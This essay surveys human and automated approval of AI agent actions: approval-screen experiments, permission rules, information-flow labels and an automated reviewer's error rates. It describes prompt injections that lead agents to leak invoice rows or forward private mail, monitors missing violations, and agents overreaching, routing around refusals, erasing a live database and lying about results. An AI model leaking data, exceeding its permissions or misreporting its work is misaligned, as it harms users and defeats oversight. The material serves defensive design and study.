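Sometimes an approval request shows no sign of the harm it would cause, so the approver can't catch it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note that contains a prompt injection, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so even an approver who reads the whole request has no reason to refuse it.

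The researchers call this a cumulative violation, meaning an action that looks acceptable on its own but breaks the user's limits because of what came before. A local violation is visible in the call itself, as when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out. Binding doesn't prevent a cumulative violation, because the harness sends exactly the file the person approved. The problem can also arise without an attacker, as when an overeager agent attaches the raw rows because an auditor would probably find them useful.

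### Four versions of the same request

In an experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 proposals, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The first screen showed only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the call. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action.

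| What the screen contained | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

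Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the consequence screen may have made no difference. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen, and the researchers suggest that a single statement may compress such a history too much.

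The extra information also leads approvers to refuse more harmless requests and take longer to decide, which matters more when harm is rare. Suppose one request in about 1,000 is harmful. If the rates in the table held, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would raise the chance of stopping the harmful request by about 31 percentage points. Approvers would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. In practice, people who rarely see a harmful request would probably refuse fewer harmless ones, but they would also read less carefully. A full account of the agent's steps therefore makes more sense for a few consequential actions than for every shell command.

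### Stating the consequence

The consequence screen follows four principles. One is to restate the user's limit, so the screen quotes "summary totals only" at the top. The user may have forgotten the exact wording by the time the agent asks, and an approver other than the user may never have seen it. Another is to show the exact action, with the tool, file and recipient taken from a trusted record.

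The screen also shows the combined consequence directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, the approver reads there that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The log contains the same facts, but the approver has to notice the relevant step and connect it with the request. Earlier work on malware warnings supports being this specific. The security blog Light Blue Touchpaper reports that people ignored general warnings that a page might harm their computer, but paid attention to warnings that described malware designed to steal their bank details.

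The approver should also be able to check every claim in the statement, because the statement can be wrong. Each part links to the recorded steps behind it, and the screen shows where evidence is missing. A monitor produces the statement by recording each call as it runs and tracking which files the agent read before it wrote a new one. It attaches the history of all those files to the new file, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. History alone can't settle the invoice case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor also has to compare how the agent made the file with what the user allowed.

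In a test on 120 actions that broke a user's limit, the monitor recognised 107, reported that it had too little evidence to judge six, and missed seven. It recognised 86% of the cumulative violations when the record was complete, but only 64% when part of it was missing. An approver who has learned to rely on the statement may be especially likely to approve an action that the monitor missed. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would notice a wrong one. The researchers say that this needs to be studied next.

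### Why the facts should come from the harness

An agent can misjudge what it has done, and a prompt injection can make it describe an action falsely. In the reports of file damage and leaks that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and lied about what had happened in 11%, for example by inventing test results. These are reports of failures, so agents' descriptions are presumably much more reliable in ordinary use, but an approval gate exists for the cases where something has gone wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners said they doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed to take.

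Kodathala and colleagues measured how much the source of the text matters, using 15 language models as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. In one condition it saw only the agent's description, and in another a card that trusted software had generated from the actual call. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests with the description and 98% with the card, and every model did better with the card.

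The models refused none of the harmless requests in the first condition, but 16% in the second. Most of these false refusals occurred because the test messages and files contained placeholder text, which the card displayed but the description left out. The models reasonably objected to sending it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment doesn't show how often people would catch the harmful requests. But if a description leaves out the harmful part of an action, a human approver can't find it there any more than a model can.

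The agent's explanation can still be useful, because the call alone may not show why the agent thinks an action serves the task. Removing the explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the models. A fluent explanation may sway people more easily than models, but the study did not test this. A cautious design would put the explanation below the facts and label it as the agent's own account.

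An exact record of the call can also leave out its effects. Zhong and colleagues point out that a command to build a program looks the same whether or not one of the packages it uses contains malicious code. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the command run but holds its file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user can then review the changed files instead of guessing the effects from the command. Staging can't undo a leak of secrets, so the system has to control access to sensitive files before the agent reads them.

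### Displays that raise confidence more than accuracy

A clearer display can make people faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and logs its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers instead of approving pending actions, but they similarly had to find an error in a long record.

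In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the assumption.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A log can mislead an approver in the same way, because a series of steps can look sensible even when one of them went wrong.

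In the third study, participants saw the full log and the list of requirements and assumptions, with links between them. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which is only two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But those who missed an error were more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. With so few participants, the true increase in confidence could be very small or very large.

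Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed to this false confidence. The display put one beside each requirement the agent's log recorded as complete, even if the log was wrong. An approval screen would repeat this mistake if it ticked "contains totals only" because the agent had said so. Well-organised evidence doesn't always cause false confidence. In the 80-person experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence screen than with the log.

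Designers can't find this problem by asking approvers how confident they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks, and their confidence was about the same on every task although their success at finding defects varied widely. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. The approval screen could help by listing what nobody has checked. In the invoice case, it could show that no one has opened the attachment since the agent created it.

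### Whether the action can be undone

Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting the only copy can look the same in an approval dialog. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing approvers whether and how an action can be reversed. This would let them see at a glance which requests deserve the most attention. The harness should determine this itself, for example by checking for a backup, because the agent may wrongly assume that one exists.

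More detail isn't always better, even when it is accurate. In the same survey, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes skip or skim an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A short screen with links to the full record suits them better than the full record alone.

The approver may also need options other than yes and no. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. Salerno and colleagues propose separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. One of their interviewees had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the user chooses "don't use my passwords for this task", the harness has to enforce that answer as a rule, not just add it to the context window as another instruction.

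### Making approval slower

Another way to get an approver to read is to require a short delay or a typed word before the approve button works. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several such designs on people who thought they were evaluating online games. One game appeared to need new software or extra permissions. In the suspicious version, the publisher's name was a misspelling of Microsoft, or the extra permission was access to every file on the computer. The delay or typing task applied only to approval, so people could refuse immediately. The delays came with a yellow highlight that moved towards the important text.

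| Dialog | Suspicious request allowed | Harmless request allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Software: ordinary dialog | 61% | 63% |
| Software: five-second delay | 31% | 60% |
| Software: retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |
| Permissions: ordinary dialog | 51% | 57% |
| Permissions: five-second delay | 27% | 36% |
| Permissions: ten-second delay | 19% | 24% |
| Permissions: retype the permission | 7% | 23% |

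In the software dialog, friction halved the number of people who installed suspicious software and hardly affected harmless installations. In the permission dialog, it also stopped many people from allowing a harmless request. The ten-second delay cut suspicious approvals by 32 percentage points and harmless ones by 34, so it did not help people tell the two apart. Many may have decided that the game wasn't worth the wait. The groups that saw friction in the permission experiment had only 28 to 37 people each, so these percentages are rough.

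The researchers then tested whether friction still works once people are used to a dialog. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes, while one line of text showed how many they had dismissed. That line then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 15% with high-contrast colours, 59% with a delay, and 73% when people had to retype the line.

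*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) improved on this test by adding groups that had seen the dialog only a few times. Heavy habituation to dialogs without friction cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. It also made some of the designs with friction less effective, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

This suggests that an approver should type something different for each request. People can learn to type "DELETE" as automatically as they click a button. Typing "4,200" before a refund at least requires them to look at the amount, whereas the code in number matching contains no information about the action. However, the designer has to know which detail matters. Typing the auditor's address would not reveal the raw invoice rows, and might draw attention away from the attachment.

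Friction also slows people down. Swiping across the important text added three or four seconds even after practice, and retyping was the slowest design in the first two experiments. A ten-second delay before each of three database changes a week would add up to half a minute. The same delay before every shell command would give developers another reason to turn the prompts off, as many already have.

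## Which actions should need approval?

Each request uses some of the approver's attention, so requiring approval for every action weakens the protection. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, while sending none leaves the agent without limits. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions the harness runs, which it refuses and which it holds for a person's approval.

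### What makes an action risky

Most published schemes sort actions by a few properties. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses whether the action is reversible and how much damage it does if it is wrong. Anthropic's automated reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Yan also considers how sensitive the data is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds whether low-trust text could have influenced the agent's plan.

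Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as much as on the action. Deleted mail that stays in a recovery folder for 30 days is easy to restore if someone notices in time. The possible damage also depends on the surroundings. OpenAI's guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all other controls are applied. Deleting a live database therefore has a much larger effective blast radius than deleting a test copy. An action that leaves the user's environment is usually hard to reverse. For example, the user can delete a draft but can't take back a message that a stranger has read.

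For sensitive data such as payroll or medical records, it makes more sense to ask for approval before the agent opens the file. The common practice is to ask only about changes, and AWS suggests as a baseline that read-only operations go ahead without approval. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customers' records and drafts replies to them. Approval before sending limits what the reply can disclose, but it doesn't undo the reading or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

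Untrusted text affects the likelihood of harm more than its severity. Sending a report to an outside address is the same action whether or not the agent has just read a stranger's email, but an agent that has read the email is more likely to be following the stranger's instructions.

An action can look harmless on all these counts and still exceed the task. In another example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. A rule that the agent may pay only invoices matched to an existing order would catch this, while a payment threshold would not.

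### Forbid, ask or allow

A standing rule assigns a kind of action to one of three outcomes, and the same command can belong in any of them. The table's row about code roughly follows the defaults of Anthropic's automated reviewer, except that the reviewer decides the middle case itself unless the user adds a rule requiring it to ask them. The other rows are illustrations.

| Command | Allow | Ask | Forbid |
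|---|---|---|---|
| Upload code changes | To the project's ordinary branches | To a branch that goes live for customers | When the upload overwrites the shared history |
| Delete messages | Into a folder that keeps them for 30 days | Permanently | When a court has ordered the company to keep them |
| Send a file | To the user's own address | To an outside auditor | When it contains customers' card numbers |

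Rules can conflict. Suppose a user writes one rule to ask before sending any mail and another to allow mail to a close colleague. Anthropic's Claude Code checks the rules that forbid, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. The user would still get a prompt for every message to the colleague, because a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broader rule. Docker's agent checks the rules in the order forbid, allow, ask, according to the company's *Permissions* documentation, so the message would go out without a prompt. Huang and Zhou recommend the same order as Docker, with a person deciding any action that the first two kinds of rule don't cover.

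Docker's order makes exceptions easy, which reduces the number of prompts. But carelessly allowing all mail would silently cancel a specific rule to ask about mail to journalists. Claude Code's order prevents this, but users who want fewer prompts have to write their "ask" rules narrowly.

The harness also has to work out what a call contains, because one shell line can chain several commands together. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits simple chains into their parts, checks each part and applies the strictest result, so permission for a harmless command doesn't cover a deletion chained to it. If the line is too complicated to split safely, Codex treats it as a single command, which a permission for one of its parts won't match. Users can add examples of commands a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule. However, Anthropic warns that a rule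 about a shell command matches the text the model usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program itself.

Rules about consequences, such as "ask before spending money", are easier for most people to understand than rules about commands, but they require a way to decide which tools spend money. Yan had a language model sort tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation, a rule that used these labels to forbid one category missed 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of all other tools. The labels also applied to tools rather than individual calls, so they could not distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 one.

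AWS advises against leaving this classification to a model that reads the untrusted content associated with the request, because that content could cause the model to mark the request as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules, optionally supplemented by a model's assessment. The rules can include factors such as frequency and time of day, for example to allow a customer-service agent's first small refund of the morning but stop the fortieth within an hour.

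Many standing rules are created when a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again. AWS recommends limiting each such permission to a specific command, resource or form of arguments, and making it revocable. It also recommends excluding high-risk operations or requiring people to renew their approval periodically. Claude Code offers to create such a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

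### When asking is worth the cost

Much the same quantities determine whether a request is worth sending and whether it is worth reading. Let p again be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and c the cost of a review. If the harness always allows the action, the expected loss is p × L.

If the harness asks, a reviewer with catch rate d reduces the expected loss from harm to p × (1 − d) × L. But the review costs c, and a false refusal rate of f adds (1 − p) × f × G, where G is the cost of refusing a harmless action. The total expected cost of asking is therefore

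> p × (1 − d) × L + c + (1 − p) × f × G

Asking is cheaper than allowing if

> p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and wrongly refuse 3% of harmless ones, which is roughly the share of all requests that Claude Code's users refuse. A review costs 75 cents, which is 90 seconds of someone's time at $30 an hour, and a wrong refusal costs $5. If the action could cause a loss of $50,000, asking for approval prevents an expected $6.80 of harm and costs about 90 cents, so it is better than allowing the action without review, even though the reviewer misses most harmful actions. If the possible loss is $100, asking still costs about 90 cents but prevents only about one cent of harm. Asking breaks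 even when the possible loss is about $6,600.

This test leaves out the option of forbidding the action, which prevents all the harm but also blocks every harmless use. If blocking a harmless use causes a loss of G, the expected loss from forbidding the action is (1 − p) × G. The table compares the three outcomes, with the lowest expected loss in bold.

| Possible loss | Cost of blocking a harmless action | Allow | Ask | Forbid |
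|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | **$0.10** | $0.99 | $5.00 |
| $50,000 | $5 | $50.00 | $44.10 | **$5.00** |
| $50,000 | $100 | $50.00 | **$46.95** | $99.90 |

In the middle row, asking is better than allowing, but forbidding is far better than either. An agent shouldn't be able to take an action that could lose $50,000 to save someone $5 of work. Asking makes sense when an action is dangerous but valuable enough that forbidding it would hurt. Even then, a reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% adds little. Raising the catch rate to 60% would cut the cost of asking in the last row from about $47 to about $24.

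Nobody knows p precisely, and some losses, such as a leaked medical record, have no clear price. The calculation is still useful because possible losses vary much more than the cost of a review does.

### Each request weakens the others

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, but among Anthropic's testers the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the number of prompts caused the whole drop, the break-even loss in the example would rise from about $5,300 to about $18,000 over the session.

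Suppose ten requests late in the session could each lose $50,000. At a catch rate of 17%, asking prevents an expected $8.50 of harm per request, and at 5% it prevents $2.50. If 50 trivial requests caused the fall, they cost $60 in lost protection, or $1.20 each. That belongs on the right side of the test, alongside the cost of the review:

> p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G + harm that the reviewer will now miss elsewhere

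Designers can easily overlook this last term, because a trivial request that the user approves in one second costs less than a cent of their time. The user also can't notice the $1.20, which only shows up if a later request turns out to be harmful.

### When people write their own rules

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people decide common cases in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, an airport trip and the tasks after it. The user's stated goals required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

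One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and passed the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

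| | Asked every time | Model review | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked every time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model-review group. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time.

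Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Most rules therefore left the decision until a prompt appeared, and participants then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

This high approval rate is partly a selection effect. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But the "never" rules blocked only 31 actions. Even if all 31 had appeared as prompts and been refused, the approval rate would have been 58%, still well above the other groups' rates. Participants may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, though Yan's data can't show whether they felt this way.

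Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group, which had fewer completed sessions than the others. These later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones. In the original random sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points with the group asked every time and 19 with the model review group. The late additions therefore don't explain the result, although the estimates from the smaller sample are less precise.

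The word "overreach" also covers some actions that people may have wanted. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 30 of the 34 who were asked about every action. No real money or data was at stake. The whole session took about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for fatigue to build up, so the study doesn't show whether writing rules would help someone who faces prompts every day.

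The results suggest that "ask" is a less cautious choice than it appears. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what the agent would propose, but their protection then depended on what they decided when the prompt appeared.

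Yan proposes showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce before they choose that rule. People might also find it easier to commit to narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient and asking about new ones. The software could suggest these rules after repeated approvals, but this risks making careless approvals permanent, as Salerno and colleagues warn. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This treats silence as consent, which is acceptable only because the user can still undo the action.

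### What permission systems offer

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to four broad rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users, not only developers, influence what an agent may do. In some, users choose permissions from a fixed list, as on a phone. Others accept rules in ordinary language, and one accepts program code. Five predict the rules from the user's request and other context, without asking the user to write any.

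Twelve of the systems try to keep the effort for users low, eleven define their rules formally enough to leave little room for interpretation, and twelve enforce the rules without relying on a model's judgement. No system does all three, partly because the aims conflict. A rule in ordinary language is easy to write, but something has to translate it into a precise check. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model generated the rules and missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.

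Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most offered either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting "Needs approval" was selected. A draft does little harm, so not asking may well have been right under the criteria above, but it contradicted the setting, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

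The commercial agents did better at letting users change or revoke a permission later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow. A standing rule that suits a one-day trip may be a bad one for the rest of the year, so a system whose rules never lapse will gradually accumulate permissions that users would not grant again.

### Asking because of where the data came from

Rules based on the type of action trigger the same approval prompt whether or not anything suspicious has happened. Another approach tracks where the agent's information came from and requires approval only when untrusted data could have influenced a consequential action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that works this way.

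FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the model produces from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, a summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted, and only people who may read all ten may read it. Before a consequential tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. The call passes if only trusted data influenced it. A call that sends data can also pass if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

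In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains planted instructions to forward private mail to an outsider. Once the agent has read that email, everything it does next counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the outsider isn't an authorised reader, so the forwarding fails the check. The agent can still send the summary to the manager if the manager is allowed to read the emails. The check works even if the model follows the planted instructions.

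A single untrusted email can taint the rest of the session. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted content in a sealed variable, which the agent can pass from one tool to another without reading it. A separate model with no tools can extract a particular item, such as a date, in a fixed format. CaMeL, a similar system, hides untrusted content from the model that plans the work. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the agent open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

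Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals these checks would avoid on the AgentDojo tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Adding labels and asking only when a call failed the check reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar numbers of completed tasks. They then built a version called PRUDENTIA, which gives the agent the rules so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of the tasks without approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

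PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten, where FIDES would need ten approvals. This saves effort, but more depends on a single answer. If the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the system will trust that item too.

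These counts come from runs without attacks, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request. For their security results, they assumed that a person would stop every harmful call sent for approval. The experiments on human approvers show that this second assumption is optimistic. Labels still help when reviewers are unreliable, because they reduce both the number of harmful calls a person has to catch and the number of prompts that divide the person's attention.

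The labels provide information about p in the formula. If untrusted influence raises the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the break-even loss falls from about $6,600 to about $660, so asking becomes worthwhile for actions with much smaller potential losses. But p is above zero even when the data is trusted. As Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, the labels offer no protection against a model that misunderstands its task. An agent that deletes the wrong folder after reading only the user's own instructions would pass every check, so irreversible actions need a separate rule.

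Someone also has to assign the labels. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 commercial and open-source agents they surveyed in April 2026 let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They argue that people don't naturally think about data this way. A company could set the labels centrally, for example by marking its own accounts system as trusted and incoming mail as untrusted, but it would have to decide how to label a customer's message that an employee has pasted into a trusted document.

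### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that needs no labels on individual pieces of data. It applies to a whole session and considers three properties:

- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three properties needs human approval or some other reliable check, because planted text could make it read private data and send it out. Removing any one of the properties prevents this attack.

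Meta illustrates this with an email assistant, which would normally have all three. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment without private data. A more useful option is to let it read everything but require approval before it writes to anyone outside a list of trusted recipients. Similarly, a travel assistant would search the web and use the customer's personal details, but ask before making a reservation or paying a deposit.

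The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, and it shows where a single approval is most useful. But it is too coarse for choosing between individual actions. Almost any useful email assistant has all three properties as soon as it opens a stranger's message, and the rule gives no basis for deciding whether a one-line acknowledgement needs the same scrutiny as a reply with a contract attached. An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

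Two properties are enough to cause a disaster even without an attacker. The Replit agent that erased a live database had access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, and no account of the incident involves planted text. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

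## Can an automated reviewer take over most approvals?

Each trivial approval prompt makes a person less likely to catch a harmful action, so companies have begun to let software answer most prompts. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, where an automated reviewer decides in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it as an option in March 2026 and has published its design, error rates and a direct comparison with people. Independent researchers have since tested it on harder cases.

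### What reaches the reviewer

In the auto mode design that Anthropic described in March, file reads, searches and other calls that can't change anything run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. The reviewer checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

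The user's standing rules still apply in auto mode, except for broad ones that allow any program in a language such as Python. Many Claude Code users had written such rules, which would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the reviewer, so the harness suspends these rules while auto mode is on. A rule that allows one particular test command stays in force, and a rule to ask still brings up a prompt.

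The reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this first stage and run. If a call is flagged, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. It works from more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a required review.

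### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. The harness also removes the results of tool calls, which is where prompt injections usually arrive. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it could also read the explanations and results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

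This design leaves the reviewer without facts that only a tool result would reveal. If an agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The harness now supplies a few such facts. According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the harness checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it and shows the reviewer the result.

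A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context window. The warning is only text the agent reads, so enforcement still depends on the reviewer.

### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false refusal therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one of them. If the reviewer doesn't return a verdict, the harness doesn't run the action.

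Letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get a harmful action through. If the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent makes three different harmful attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, assuming the misses are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the attempts would resemble each other, and most agents look for a safer way instead. Still, the added risk is a reason to limit repeated refusals.

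### Reading a vague remark as consent

Auto mode's March error rates come from Anthropic's own tests. The reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The test also included only overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It left out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

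In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the branch's shared history, which the user never mentioned. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

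This error brings back part of the problem with in-band approval. The agent can't forge consent, because it can't write the user's messages. But a remark in conversation isn't tied to an exact action, so a model has to interpret which actions it covers. The user would know whether they meant to allow overwriting the branch.

Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects. By late November, the documentation said that to clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action. The reviewer also blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation, but it looks for those statements in the session's record each time, so compaction can remove them, much as Summer Yue believed it had removed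 hers. For a guarantee, the documentation recommends a standing rule that forbids the action.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but large organisations and customers who use Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on. By late November it was the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Users can choose another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

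On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on individual and team plans. It had tested the mode before extending it, but published data only for Claude Code. Error rates measured on programming work may not hold for an agent that handles email and documents, where users often have no version history.

### People and the reviewer on the same commands

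Anthropic's study with paid testers allows a direct comparison because the company also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands the testers saw. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of them and the testers refused 143. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
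|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and auto mode approved it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 (89.0%), so having a person answer every prompt in the study would have stopped 6 more, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

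The gain is small partly because the testers rarely refused anything and their refusals overlapped with auto mode's. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of six. Those commands were probably harder for both to recognize as ones to refuse.

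In general, if the automated reviewer catches a share a of harmful actions, and a person catches a share h of what it misses, their combined catch rate is

> a + (1 − a) × h

For the testers, h was about 5%. If a person caught 60% of what the reviewer missed, the combined rate would be about 96%.

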